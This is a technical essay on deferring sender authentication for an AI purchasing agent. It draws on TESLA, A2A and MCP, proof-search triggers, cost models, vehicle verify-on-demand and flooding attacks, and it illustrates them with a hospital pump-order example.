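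The receiver can't check the MAC yet, but it has to establish that the key was still secret when the packet arrived. It records the arrival time T on its own clock and adds D, the most that its clock can lag behind the sender's. If interval 0 began at T<sub>0</sub> and each interval lasts T<sub>int</sub>, the latest interval the sender could have reached is:

> x = ⌊(T + D − T<sub>0</sub>) / T<sub>int</sub>⌋

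The receiver stores the packet for later checking only if x < i + d, because the sender discloses K<sub>i</sub> in interval i + d.

Suppose intervals last one second, starting from time 0, with d = 3 and D = 0.4 seconds. The sender will disclose the key for interval 10 in interval 13. If a packet from interval 10 arrives at 11.9 seconds, then x = 12, and the receiver stores it. If it arrives at 12.7 seconds, then x = 13, and the packet fails the test. The key may still be secret, but the receiver can't be sure.

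When the sender discloses K<sub>10</sub>, the receiver applies F repeatedly to confirm that K<sub>10</sub> leads back to a key it already trusts. It then recomputes the MAC and accepts or discards the stored message. If the packet containing K<sub>10</sub> gets lost, the receiver can compute K<sub>10</sub> from any later key.

A TESLA receiver can never authenticate a packet that fails the arrival test, even a genuine one. Perrig and colleagues call checking the timing conditions "by far the most delicate point" of an implementation, and say receivers should record the arrival time as soon as possible. They also warn against running TESLA on top of software that delays packets and hides their arrival times. A hospital agent that empties its queue once an hour and only then records the time would also lose the true arrival times.

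Perrig and colleagues allow an application to use packets before authenticating them if it can undo the effects. For instance, a video player could show unauthenticated video and, if authentication later fails, stop and warn the viewer to ignore the last few moments.

A TESLA receiver checks every stored packet once it has the key, usually after about one network round trip, so TESLA is not lazy in the sense used here. But a receiver could leave a packet unchecked for months if it kept the packet, a record that it passed the arrival test, and a later key. By then the key would be public, so only the receiver's own record would distinguish the packet from a forgery. For the same reason, TESLA cannot prove a message's origin to a third party. A lazy user of Off-the-Record Messaging could rely on a similar record, because publishing a MAC key casts doubt only on messages that arrive afterwards,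 as does the theft of a signing key.

Storing unchecked packets lets an attacker fill the receiver's memory with forgeries. Perrig and colleagues propose, among other remedies, adding a second MAC made with a key that the whole group shares. The receiver checks this MAC immediately to reject packets from outsiders, and verifies later which member sent each remaining packet. A hospital could do the same with its supplier network if it trusts the suppliers not to flood it but thinks they might impersonate one another.

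### Sending credentials or fetching them

To check M's signature, the agent also needs the certificates that connect K to M. M can attach them to the notice, or the agent can fetch them when it needs them.

In Taos, a request carries only a number that stands for the sender's identity. If the receiving program needs to identify the sender, its operating system calls back the sender's machine, which confirms that the requesting process may use that identity and returns a signed certificate. Wobber and colleagues write that the system generates credentials "lazily, only when needed", so the number may arrive before the credentials exist. This avoids attaching more than a kilobyte of credentials to each request, and the receiver can reuse the result for up to 30 minutes.

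Nearly 80 people used the system daily for a year, so the method works for live requests, but it would not work for the pump notice. To save time, Taos does not sign the requests themselves. When a process ends, the sender's machine deletes the record of which identities the process could use, and when a user logs out, the machine discards the session key needed to renew the user's credentials. Even if the machine were still running a month later, it might be unable to prove who made a particular request.

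*An Abductive Protocol for Authorization Credential Gathering in Distributed Systems* (Becker, Mackay and Dillaway, 2009) discusses a similar problem with credentials that prove permission rather than identity. In its example, a clinician, Alice, wants to read the health record of a patient, Bob. The record server requires signed statements that Alice is a clinician, that she is treating Bob at a recognised hospital, and that Bob consents. If the server waits until Alice's request to fetch these statements, it may query one provider unnecessarily when information it already has shows that another condition fails. A firewall also prevents the server from reaching the hospital's credential service, and Bob may not yet have given his consent.

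In Becker and colleagues' protocol, Alice asks the server in advance which statements would be enough to give her access. The server tries to prove that she may have access, assuming any missing statements, and gives her a list of what it assumed. She sends the list to the hospital, which adds its statements and forwards everything to the website where patients register consent. Alice later presents the complete set with her request, and the server can check it without contacting anyone.

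This advance work can be slow when there are many ways to satisfy the rules. In a test built to produce many answers, four authorities could each vouch for any of four roles, and listing all 256 possible combinations took 47 seconds. The list also reveals much of the server's policy, and the statements may no longer be enough if that policy changes before Alice makes her request.

The hospital could apply the same idea by requiring suppliers to attach their certificates to every notice and verifying them only when a pump order comes up. It would still have to ask about revocations at that point, since a certificate may have been revoked after the notice arrived. Becker and colleagues' point about wasted queries also suggests that the agent should first do the checks it can do locally, such as confirming that M has the authority to withdraw the pump, and contact others only if the claim passes.

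### What agent protocols leave for a later check

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to exchange messages and tasks. An agent describes itself in an Agent Card, which other agents read before dealing with it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines a format for digital signatures on these cards. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article on the software firm API7's website, explains that signing is optional but that clients should verify any signature present. The client's operator still has to decide which signers to accept and how to handle revoked keys.

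The signer converts the card to a standard form with a fixed order and spacing, so that reformatting doesn't invalidate the signature. According to a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, the signature names a key, which the verifier fetches from a published set. If the publisher removes the key before a late check, the verifier may be unable to check a genuine card. A lazy agent should therefore save the key when it saves the card. It should also accept key sets only from addresses it trusts, because a forger could direct it to a set containing the forger's own key.

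A card's signature does not cover the messages that the agent sends later. According to *A2A*, a set of anonymous notes on the specification, credentials travel in the headers of web requests, separately from the message content, and the server should check them on every request, which is eager authentication. If the hospital's agent stores only the content, it has nothing to check a month later. Saving the headers would help little, because they often contain a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it and does not depend on what the message says. Intruders could also steal the thousands of tokens that the agent would have to keep.

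The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced, connects AI systems to outside tools and data. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) found that the protocol at the time provided communication and optional access controls but not broader authentication or identity management. Access controls determine whether a request goes through, but they don't by themselves attach lasting evidence of origin to the answer.

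South and colleagues argue that, even over a secure channel, each agent must show that it represents the person or organisation it claims to represent. Otherwise, a malicious agent could pose as a hospital and send an insurer fraudulent claims. They propose a signed delegation credential that identifies the agent, the user who authorised it, and what it may do. If M's sales agent attached such a credential to the pump notice, the hospital could later verify that M had authorised that agent to announce withdrawals. The agent would also have to sign the notice with a key named in the credential, because the credential alone would not prove that the agent wrote message 417.

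Even a signed notice might not come from M's agent if another company hosts the agent on its computers. The host can change the agent's output or write messages in the agent's name. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) says that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that A2A and a Model Context Protocol identity scheme both assume an honest host.

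Grigor and colleagues propose Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), which starts with a document that specifies the agent's configuration and how to verify each of its components. Each output then comes with proof that it came from running that configuration. For calls to outside services such as a language model, they favour notarised records of TLS connections, which give the receiver evidence that an ordinary TLS connection does not leave. Notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct calls.

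Suppliers would have to agree to produce these proofs. A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work, a principle that the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "Opaque Execution". VET is meant to limit what a proof reveals, but a supplier would still have to disclose enough about its agent for others to verify it.

VET also doesn't prevent a host from delaying messages or choosing which ones to release. M's host could hold back a genuine withdrawal notice and deliver it after M had put the P7 back on sale. The proof would still be valid. The hospital could detect the delay only if the proof also covered the date M's agent wrote the notice.

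## How an agent notices that an unchecked claim matters

When the hospital needs a pump, its agent may hold thousands of unchecked claims, only a few of which affect the order. To find those few, the agent needs a trigger, a condition that makes it stop and authenticate the sender of a stored claim. If the trigger fires too often, the agent checks nearly everything, like an eager agent, and if it fires too rarely, the agent may act on a forgery.

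At least three events can trigger a check of a claim's sender: the agent uses the claim in a proof, the claim contradicts something the agent believes, or the agent is about to act. The first gives the clearest algorithm.

### Searching as if every claim were genuine

A proof here is a chain of rules that leads from the agent's beliefs to a goal, such as the conclusion that it should order a particular pump. The support of that conclusion is the set of claims and rules on which it depends. The agent first searches for a proof as if every unchecked claim were genuine, then authenticates the senders of only those claims that the proof uses:

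```
decide(goal):
    excluded = claims that have already failed a check
    repeat:
        proof = search(goal, using beliefs and all claims not in excluded)
        if there is no proof:
            return "not established"
        for each unchecked claim in support(proof), in the chosen order:
            result = authenticate(claim)
            store result in the claim's provenance record
            if result is not "passed":
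                add claim to excluded
                go back to the search
        return proof
```

During the search, the agent treats an unchecked claim as an assumption, not a belief. In the rule that links messages to beliefs, it assumes *authentic(m, j)* but still requires *trusted(j, p)*. The agent doesn't trust a distributor to say whether the manufacturer, M, has withdrawn a pump, so a distributor's message can't help to prove the withdrawal, and the agent never checks who sent it. Minami and Kotz's *Secure Context-sensitive Authorization* describes such a filter for systems that decide who may use a resource. Each party has "integrity policies" that list, for each kind of fact, whose answers it accepts.

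Suppose the P7 is the hospital's usual pump. The agent's rules allow it to order a rival model, the Q3, if M has withdrawn the P7 and some firm has the Q3 in stock. The search finds a proof that uses message 417, the withdrawal notice, and message 530, in which firm X claims to have Q3s in stock. Message 417 passes its check, but 530 fails. The agent excludes 530, searches again and finds a proof that uses 417 and message 544, a similar claim from firm Y. The agent has already verified 417, so it needs to check only 544. That message passes, so the agent can order from firm Y after checking three senders.

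The agent excludes another claim each time it returns to the search, so with n unchecked claims it searches at most n + 1 times, provided that each search ends. If it can't complete a check, it excludes the claim for this decision only. A notice in M's name that turns out to come from M's distributor counts as a failed check. The result "not established" means only that the agent lacks grounds for the goal.

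Appel and Felten (1999) show in *Proof-Carrying Authentication* that a finished proof may need few signatures. In their system, the party requesting access builds the proof, and the server only has to check it. In one example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server. Her proof has five premises. Three come from Bob's security policy, and the other two are digital signatures, one on her request and one on a certificate for her key. Bob has to check those two signatures, but not any other certificates Alice may hold.

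An agent can collect the claims in a proof only if it can see the proof. In the basic version of Minami and Kotz's system, several computers build a proof together, and each returns only a result, such as true or false, to protect confidential facts such as where a person is. If another hospital's agent returned only a result when asked about the P7, the first hospital couldn't tell whether the answer depended on an unchecked message. It would have to treat the answer as a single claim by the other hospital and decide whether to trust that hospital's checking.

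### Checking during the search or after it

An agent could instead authenticate each claim as soon as its search reaches it. Suppose the hospital needs the Q3 by Friday, and the agent considers firms X, Y and Z in turn, looking for a stock message from each firm and then a promise of delivery. All three have sent stock messages, but only Z has promised delivery by Friday. An agent that checks during the search authenticates the withdrawal notice, three stock messages and Z's promise, five messages in all. An agent that waits for a complete proof authenticates only three, the notice and Z's two messages.

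Checking during the search reveals forgeries earlier. If the withdrawal notice is forged, the agent finds out before it considers any firm. An agent that waits must complete a proof first, and a forger could make it complete hundreds by sending attractive stock messages under different names. Which method takes less work depends on how much work searching takes compared with checking. A sensible compromise is to verify a signature during the search if the agent already has the key, and to postpone any check that requires the network.

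Research on access control offers the nearest measurements. *Distributed proving in access-control systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2005) compares ways of proving that a person may use a resource when the necessary credentials belong to many different people. *Efficient, Usable Proof-Construction Strategies for Distributed Access-Control Systems* (Garriss, 2008) expands on this work. Garriss calls a strategy eager if one device builds the whole proof and asks others only for credentials, so it has to guess which credentials exist. Under the lazy strategy, the device asks for help as soon as it reaches a question about somebody else's statements. To show that the department head approves, for example, it asks the department head's device to prove that part.

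Garriss simulated both strategies on a policy modelled on a building at Carnegie Mellon University. With 253 principals, an average access took this many requests:

| | Eager | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| First access, saving no results | 3,798 | 2,061 |
| First access, saving successes and failures | 894.5 | 404 |
| Later access by someone else to another room | 894.5 | 218.3 |

The lazy strategy does better on a later access because the devices that helped with the first access have saved their parts of the proof, whereas under the eager strategy only the first person's device has saved anything. Garriss also proves that the lazy strategy finds a proof whenever the eager one does.

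"Lazy" has a different meaning here than in "lazy authentication". Garriss's system verifies a certificate before using it as a fact in a proof, so it authenticates eagerly under both strategies. The figures therefore measure how much work it takes to look for evidence, not how well either strategy handles forgeries.

They do suggest that the hospital's agent should save failed checks. More than half of the requests in the simulation repeated earlier ones, but saving only successful answers helped little, because most of the repeated requests correctly failed. Saving failures as well cut the number of requests by up to 75%. Saving the general shape of a finished proof also helped. In a simulation with 93 principals, a person's later accesses to similar rooms then took three requests each under either strategy. A hospital agent that had saved the shape of its last pump order could likewise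 look directly for a withdrawal notice, a stock message and a delivery date.

*Efficient Proving for Practical Distributed Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2007) applies the idea of delaying a step until it would be useful. More than 35 people at a university were using the researchers' system every day to open doors and log in to computers with their phones. In one example, Charlie wants to enter a machine room that Alice manages, and her phone looks for a way to let him in. Some options require her to sign a new credential, and others require a request to the department. The phone skips these demanding steps at first and returns to them only if they would help complete the proof that Charlie may enter.

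A straightforward extension of the earlier method took over five minutes on Alice's phone, a Nokia N70. The new method found the most common options in two seconds and all of them in well under a minute. The delay doesn't explain all of the speedup, because Bauer and colleagues also made the phone work out chains of delegation in advance and gave it better rules for guiding the search. On a larger simulated policy, however, the quick version found only 43% of the possible solutions.

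Charlie's problem is harder than the hospital's in one respect, because his phone has to pause part of its search when a step requires another device. Garriss explains that the search leaves a marker at that step and suspends that branch of the proof, because the answer may bring new credentials. The phone runs the query again when the answer arrives. The hospital's agent can continue its search past an unchecked claim, because an identity check usually returns only a result.

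Garriss also warns that the credentials in a proof may each have been valid at some point while the device was building it, but never all at the same time. The hospital's agent runs the same risk if it combines a result from Monday with one from Thursday. Before it places an order, it should check again whether any claim in the proof has been revoked.

### The cheapest order for checks that must all pass

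If a proof uses several unchecked claims, all of them have to pass, and the agent can stop at the first failure. Let c be the cost of a check and q the probability that it passes. If the results are independent, the agent should start with the claim that has the lowest value of:

> c / (1 − q)

To see why, take two checks, A and B, that come one after the other. The agent always pays for the one it does first, and pays for the other only if the first passes. Its average cost is therefore c<sub>A</sub> + q<sub>A</sub>c<sub>B</sub> if it starts with A, and c<sub>B</sub> + q<sub>B</sub>c<sub>A</sub> if it starts with B. Starting with A is cheaper when:

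> c<sub>A</sub> + q<sub>A</sub>c<sub>B</sub> < c<sub>B</sub> + q<sub>B</sub>c<sub>A</sub>

This rearranges to c<sub>A</sub> / (1 − q<sub>A</sub>) < c<sub>B</sub> / (1 − q<sub>B</sub>). Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't affect the average cost of the others, so the agent can put a longer list in the best order by swapping neighbours until no neighbouring pair is out of order.

Suppose that authenticating the withdrawal notice costs 10 units and has a 0.99 chance of passing, while authenticating a stock message from an unfamiliar firm costs 2 and has a 0.8 chance. The values of c / (1 − q) are 1,000 and 10, so the agent should start with the stock message:

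- *Stock message first:* 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10
- *Withdrawal notice first:* 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 11.98

The easier check doesn't always come first. If the stock message had a 0.99 chance of passing and the notice only 0.5, dividing each check's effort by its chance of failing would give 200 for the stock message and 20 for the notice. Starting with the notice would take 11 units of effort on average, compared with 11.9 for starting with the stock message.

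A different rule applies if any one of several claims would be enough, as when two firms both claim to have the Q3. The agent can stop once it verifies one, so it should start with the claim that has the lowest c / q.

The assumption of independence fails if one key signed both messages, since anyone who stole the key could have forged both. The agent should check the certificate for that key once and apply the result to both messages. The estimates of q may also be poor. The agent can base them on past checks of messages in a sender's name, but a hundred routine price lists that passed are weak evidence that a notice is genuine when a rival had a reason to forge it.

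### Waiting for a contradiction

An agent could also leave claims unchecked until one contradicts something it believes. In ASTREA, a framework for agents that exchange information, an agent similarly believes what others tell it unless this would make its beliefs inconsistent (Watson and De Vos, 2011). However, ASTREA responds to a contradiction by disbelieving something and never checks identities.

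In their main example, the agent knows that Tweety is a bird. It also has a default, a rule that applies unless there is a reason against it:

> `fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X)`

This means that X can fly if X is a bird and the agent can't show that X is abnormal. The agent therefore believes that Tweety can fly. Another agent then reports that Tweety cannot fly and that a second bird, Sally, can. The first agent can restore consistency by disbelieving the report or by supposing that Tweety is abnormal for an unknown reason. If it disbelieves the report, it also loses the statement about Sally, because ASTREA accepts or rejects each response as a whole. Watson and De Vos leave partial acceptance for future work. If a single signature covers the whole message, rejecting everything is the right policy when the identity check fails.

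The agent can use trust to choose between these options. Suppose it ranks agent1 at 3, itself at 2 and agent2 at 1, with higher ranks meaning more trust. If agent1 reports that Tweety cannot fly and agent2 reports that it can, the agent prefers to disbelieve the sources it trusts less, so it concludes that Tweety cannot fly. ASTREA assumes that the name attached to each response is correct, so a lazy agent should authenticate the senders before it compares their ranks.

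Now suppose agent1 adds that Tweety is a penguin. Under the agent's own rules, penguins are abnormal birds that cannot fly, so the default no longer applies to Tweety. The report is now consistent with everything the agent believes, and the agent concludes that Tweety cannot fly. If agent1's report is the only one, no contradiction arises.

A forger can do the same with pumps. The hospital's agent may assume that any pump in its catalogue is on sale unless it knows of an exception. A bare message that nobody can buy the P7 would then contradict its beliefs. But if the forger adds that M has recalled the P7 over a faulty battery, and the agent's rules treat a recall as an exception, there is no contradiction. This trigger is therefore less likely to catch a forger who tells a better story.

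An added reason can also change the result of a vote. Under one of ASTREA's strategies, each agent has as many votes as its rank. Agent1 has 3 votes, which ties with the first agent's 2 plus agent2's 1. Once agent1 mentions the penguin, the first agent's beliefs no longer conflict with the report. Only agent2 then votes against it, so agent1 wins 3 to 1.

Whether a contradiction arises also depends on how the programmer writes the default. Watson and De Vos point out that another standard form applies only if the agent has no evidence that the bird cannot fly. With that form, the agent would accept even the bare report without conflict. They chose a form that requires the other agent to supply a reason.

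A contradiction also doesn't arise if the agent has no beliefs on the subject. The agent in the example has never heard of a bird called Sam, so it accepts another agent's report that Sam is a penguin. The hospital's agent would accept a forged notice about a new pump just as easily.

When a contradiction arises, the older message may be the false one. Suppose a forged withdrawal notice arrives on Monday, and the contradiction appears only on Wednesday, when M's genuine price list arrives and still offers the P7. If the agent checks only the newest message, it will confirm the price list and leave the forgery in its memory, so it should authenticate every unchecked claim on both sides. This trigger can also reveal the problem weeks before anyone orders a pump, when M is more likely to have records of what it sent.

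### Waiting for an action

The remaining trigger is an impending action, such as placing an order. An agent about to act knows that it is time to check, but it still needs the proof search to find the claims that support the action.

The three triggers respond to different events:

| Event | Use in a proof | Contradiction | Impending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice arrives and fits the agent's beliefs | No | No | No |
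| The agent uses the notice in a private spending forecast | Yes | No | No |
| A price list arrives that still offers the P7 | No | Yes | No |
| The agent is about to order a Q3 because of the notice | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent can check unverified claims every time it uses them in a proof, or only before it acts. If it waits until it acts, it avoids checking message 417 if nobody ever uses the private forecast. But it has to label the forecast as conditional on message 417 and copy that condition to anything it derives from the forecast. Otherwise, when it later sets a budget, the agent won't see that the proof depends on an unchecked claim.

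Verifying a claim's sender only before acting on the claim makes sense if most of the agent's conclusions never lead to an action and the agent reliably records which ones depend on unverified claims. If it can't keep such records, it should verify the sender whenever it stores a conclusion based on the claim. Which actions require verification is a policy decision that depends largely on how hard they are to undo. A contradiction is best treated as an extra warning, since a careful forger can avoid causing one.

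### Claims that matter without appearing in the proof

Bauer and colleagues consider only monotonic logics, in which new credentials can add conclusions but never remove them. An agent that uses defaults can lose a conclusion when it accepts a new claim, and a trigger based only on the claims that support a proof may miss this.

Suppose the hospital's programmer had written the ordering rules this way:

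> `order(p7) :- pump_needed, not withdrawn(p7)`
>
> `order(q3) :- pump_needed, not order(p7)`

When the agent includes the unchecked notice in its search, it can't prove `order(p7)`, so it orders a Q3. The only positive premise in the proof for ordering the Q3 is that the hospital needs a pump. The notice caused the switch, but an agent that collects only the proof's premises will miss it. A rival could therefore forge the notice and win the order without having its identity checked.

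Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Truthfulness of Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, give an example of a fact that changes a verdict without proving anything. John says he comes from a poor family. An observer later learns that he attends an expensive college and concludes that his statement is false, because she assumes that such students normally come from rich families. She then learns that he has a full scholarship because of financial hardship, which normally indicates a poor family. The two default assumptions conflict, so unless she has a reason to prefer one, she believes neither conclusion, and her verdict changes from "false" to "unknown".

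Suppose the news of the scholarship came in an unchecked message. The observer has no proof that John is poor or that he isn't, so she can't find the message by looking through a proof. Although the message cleared John of lying, an agent that checks claims only when they support a conclusion would never check who sent it.

A claim can also remove an option before the agent compares the others. Suppose the agent receives an unchecked claim that firm X has lost its licence. It drops X from its shortlist, compares Y with Z and proves that Y is cheaper. Even if the proof uses only authenticated prices, the agent will pay too much if the claim was false and X was cheaper than both. To prevent this, the agent should record a reason for each exclusion and treat those reasons as part of the support for its final choice.

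A claim that affects where the agent looks first is harder to trace. For example, an unchecked message that Z has the best prices this month might lead the agent to look at Z first and accept the first offer within its budget. Z's offer is genuine and every premise in the proof passes its check, but the agent might have bought from Y without the message. Search order affects the result if the agent stops at the first acceptable answer or runs out of time. If the agent searches exhaustively and only wants to know whether something is provable, the order affects only how long the search takes. The simplest protection is to keep unchecked claims out of the rules for choosing where to look first.

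Saved failures can also affect a search. Garriss notes that a saved failure becomes wrong if someone later creates a credential that makes the proof possible. For example, a hospital agent that had recorded "no firm can deliver by Friday" might skip that branch without considering a new offer. The agent should therefore record which claims it had when the search failed, and search again if those claims change.

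An agent can look for hidden influence of all these kinds by making the decision twice, first with every unchecked claim admitted and then with none. If the answers differ, at least one of the claims matters. The test takes only two decisions, but it can miss claims that cancel each other out. Suppose one unchecked message withdraws the P7 and a later one puts it back on sale. The agent orders a P7 whether it admits both or neither, but it shouldn't if the withdrawal is genuine and the later message is forged.

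Leaving out one claim at a time catches this case, because the answer changes when the agent leaves out the later message. The method fails if two messages say the P7 is back on sale, because the answer stays the same when the agent leaves out only one of them. To be certain, the agent would have to try every combination of the unchecked claims that might bear on the decision. Ten claims require 1,024 trials, and each extra claim doubles the number, though that many trials may be reasonable before a large purchase.

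An agent may do better not to rely on the absence of a message. Appel and Felten describe a statement that holds unless its author has revoked it. The author regularly signs a complete list of revoked statements, with an expiry time. Until that time, any statement missing from the list still holds. The proof includes the signed list as a premise, so the agent can find the list and authenticate its signer.

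M could do the same by signing a complete list of its withdrawn pumps every Monday. The agent would rely only on the current list to decide whether the P7 was still on sale, so a forged notice would have no effect on the order. Someone who blocked the list could still delay a purchase, because the agent would have to ask M about the P7, but they couldn't divert the order to another firm with a forged notice.

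## What deferral saves and what it costs

An agent that defers identity checks skips most of them, but it has to keep evidence for every message, and the checks it does run may take longer because the evidence is old. Four averages determine which method takes less work:

- *c*, the cost of checking a sender when the message arrives
- *s*, the added cost of storing a claim unchecked, with its evidence of origin and provenance record
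- *r*, the share of stored claims that the agent eventually has to check
- *d*, the extra cost of a late check, such as finding an old certificate and asking whether anyone has revoked it

An eager agent pays c for every message. A lazy agent pays s for every message and c + d for the share it checks, so its average cost per message is:

> s + r(c + d)

Suppose that for the hospital's agent c is 50 milliseconds (ms), s is 0.1 ms, d is 100 ms and r is 2%. These figures, like the hospital's 10,000 messages a day, are invented to illustrate the method. The eager agent spends 500 seconds a day on checks. The lazy agent spends 0.1 + 0.02 × 150 = 3.1 ms per message, or 31 seconds a day.

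The two methods cost the same when:

> r = (c − s) / (c + d)

The break-even share here is 49.9 / 150, or about 33%. If the hospital needed to check more of its messages than that, checking them all on arrival would take less work. The result depends heavily on d. If a late check took no longer than an early one, lazy checking would take less work until the hospital needed to check 99.8% of its messages.

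The share r can be larger than the share of claims the agent ends up using. In the earlier example of ordering a Q3, the final proof used two claims, but the agent ran three checks because one of the stock messages was forged.

### What a successful forgery costs

So far the model counts only work. To include harm, let f be the share of messages that are forged, h the chance that a forged claim takes effect before the agent checks it, and L the loss when that happens, including the work of undoing whatever the agent concluded from it. Lazy checking then costs less overall only if:

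> f × h × L < c − s − r(c + d)

With the hospital's figures, the right-hand side is 50 − 3.1 = 46.9 ms per message. If 1% of messages are forged and each successful forgery wastes 1,000,000 ms of work (about 17 minutes), h must stay below about 0.47%. The hospital receives 100 forged messages a day and saves 469 seconds a day by deferring checks. Each successful forgery wastes 1,000 seconds, so the hospital breaks even at about one every two days.

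That sounds generous only because the example measures the loss in computing time. Suppose a computer costs 5 cents an hour and a wrong pump order costs $5,000. The 469 seconds are then worth about two-thirds of a cent. The hospital would break even at one successful forgery every 2,100 years, so it shouldn't defer checks just to save processor time.

Deferral saves much more when each check takes money or staff time. If a clerk had to phone the supplier at $1 a call, checking every message would cost $10,000 a day, while checking only the 2% that matter would cost $200. The $9,800 saved would cover the losses from nearly two wrong orders a day.

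The hardest quantity to estimate is h. It would be zero if the trigger caught every use of an unchecked claim, but a claim can influence a decision without appearing in the proof, for instance by changing where the agent looks first. Forgeries that work this way never trigger a check, so the hospital can't estimate h by counting the forgeries its checks have caught.

It also cannot treat f, h and L as unrelated averages, because a forger who understands the agent will write messages that avoid the trigger and affect expensive orders. A hospital might receive thousands of clumsy forgeries that do little harm and one careful forgery that causes most of the damage.

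The model also assumes that an eager check would have stopped the forgery. A forgery made with a stolen key would have passed that check, so the resulting loss isn't due to deferral.

### Cars that can't check every message

Processor time matters more when a computer can't finish all the checks in time. *Vehicle Safety Communications* (Ahmed-Zaid, Bai and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of the verify-on-demand method that Weimerskirch and Krishnan proposed for cars. Five carmakers ran the project with the US Department of Transportation. Each car broadcasts its position and speed about ten times a second and may receive up to 1,000 such messages a second.

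The cars' 400 MHz computers took 26.5 ms to verify one digital signature when idle, and 28.5 ms with the safety applications running. At the slower speed, a computer could do about 35 checks a second. Checking 1,000 messages a second would take 28.5 seconds of computing every second, so the cars could not check every message on arrival at that rate without faster hardware or a check that needed less computation.

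Under verify-on-demand, the safety software first works out whether a message indicates a threat, such as a car in the driver's blind spot. If the threat exceeds a set level, the computer verifies the message's signature before warning the driver, and discards the threat if the signature fails. It never checks the signatures of routine messages.

Ahmed-Zaid and colleagues estimated that at most 20 messages a second would need a check. For their worst case, the blind-spot warning, they assumed that a car meets at most four new vehicles on each side per second, which gives eight messages. They also left room for other messages, such as warnings from roadside equipment. Emergency braking warnings are too rare to affect the total.

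Twenty messages out of 1,000 is 2%, the same share as in the hospital example, and checking them takes 0.57 seconds of computing per second. In tests with up to 60 vehicles, the method worked with all the project's safety applications. The tests show it could run on a cheap computer, but the limit of 20 checks a second is a design estimate and isn't based on a count of threatening messages on real roads.

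Deferring verification also complicates the design. Normally, a security program rejects bad messages before they reach the safety software, so programmers can write and test the two separately. With verify-on-demand, the safety software processes unverified messages and selects which ones to check, so an error in its threat estimate can become a security hole. In the standard configuration, the computer also verifies only the first message about each threat and relies on that check for later messages about the same threat.

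The project also tried to make each check faster. With TESLA, which uses MACs and discloses each key later, a check took 0.3 ms, so a car could check all 1,000 messages in 0.3 seconds of computing. But the car needs both the message and its key before it can check the message. When senders put each key in their next message, the delay was at least 100 ms. When they sent keys in separate packets, the extra traffic contributed to heavy packet loss, and cars could not verify many messages.

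A combined scheme put both a signature and TESLA data on every message. The receiver normally used TESLA and checked the signature only if the TESLA key didn't arrive. In one version, this worked poorly with more than eight vehicles when many packets were lost, because the signature checks used up the computer's capacity. A check that takes a lot of computation may overwhelm an agent when many messages need it at once, even if the agent rarely needs that check and its average load is low.

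### Flooding either kind of agent

Because each check takes time, an attacker can overload a receiver by sending junk. Jin and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Accountable, Scalable and DoS-resilient Secure Vehicular Communication*, describe this problem for cars that check every message. If a check takes 4 ms, a car can verify 250 messages a second, which is the normal traffic from 25 neighbouring cars. But the radio channel can carry about 2,000 a second. An attacker can fill it with messages that have made-up signatures, and the car has to check each one before rejecting it.

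Genuine messages expire while they wait to be checked. In simulations of an attack, a car that checked messages in order of arrival lost between 50% and nearly all of the genuine ones. Faster hardware helps, but even the dedicated chip that Jin and Papadimitratos cite takes about 1 ms per check, which limits a car to about 1,000 messages a second.

The hospital's eager agent can check 20 messages a second, or about 1.7 million a day. If an attacker sent 10 million junk messages in a day, the eager agent would need nearly six days to check them. The lazy agent could store them all in about 17 minutes of computing time. At 5 kilobytes each, they would take up 50 gigabytes.

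A better-informed attacker would target whatever triggers the lazy agent's checks. Suppose a forger learns that the hospital is about to buy pumps and sends 10,000 cheap offers under invented names. If the agent's rules accept offers from unfamiliar firms, its search may pick one forged offer after another. At 150 ms per late check, the agent would spend 25 minutes rejecting them before it reached a genuine offer, plus the time spent searching.

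Researchers disagree about how serious this weakness is for cars. Ahmed-Zaid and colleagues argue that verify-on-demand and eager checking are equally vulnerable, because an attacker who wants to force checks can send messages that look threatening. *Feasibility of Verify-on-Demand in VANETs* (2016), a paper on wireless networks between vehicles, reports a "massive denial of service weakness" in verify-on-demand and recommends verifying every message.

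The first argument seems right if both methods run on the same computer, since each can do the same number of checks a second. But verify-on-demand is attractive mainly because it can run on a cheaper computer. If a car can do 35 checks a second and normally needs 20, it has only 15 to spare, so a few dozen forged threats a second would use up its capacity. A car built to check 1,000 messages a second could handle far more.

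Limiting the store of unchecked claims protects the agent's memory, but the agent must then choose which claims to discard. If it drops the oldest ones, an attacker can push out the genuine P7 notice by sending enough junk. If it allows each claimed sender 100 unchecked messages, a forger can use up the manufacturer's allowance by sending messages in its name. The agent should set limits by the network connection that delivered the messages, because it can identify the connection without trusting the names in the messages.

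Both kinds of agent can also use a quick test to reject obvious junk before a full check. Jin and Papadimitratos do this for cars by attaching to each message a value from a chain that only the sender could continue. Once a car has verified one of the sender's messages, it can quickly reject later ones that don't fit the chain, but it still verifies a signature before accepting anything. With this and other measures, fewer than 1% of genuine messages expired in their simulated attacks, and verification took 50 ms on average.

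Jin and Papadimitratos describe a risk of accepting messages after only a quick MAC check and leaving the signature for later, as schemes like TESLA allow. An attacker sends a false message with a valid MAC and a made-up signature. Other cars accept the message and act on it because the MAC matches. If one of them later discovers the deception and wants to report the attacker, it has no evidence of who sent the message. The signature fails, and the MAC proves nothing because the key is public by then.

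*Future proofing Secure V2V Communication against Clogging DoS Attacks* (2024) recommends a quick test followed by a mandatory signature check. A purchasing agent has more time than a car, so it can postpone the signature check, provided it doesn't act on the quick test alone.

### Reusing one check for many messages

The basic model assumes that an eager agent spends the full 50 ms checking every message, which is an overestimate if the same suppliers write every day. Most of that time might go on obtaining and checking the supplier's certificate, and the agent can save the result and reuse it.

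Suppose checking a certificate takes 48 ms and checking a signature takes 2 ms. If the 10,000 messages come from 200 suppliers and the agent checks each certificate once a day, eager checking takes 20 seconds for the signatures and 9.6 seconds for the certificates, or 29.6 seconds in all. This is less than the 31 seconds a lazy agent needs without a cache.

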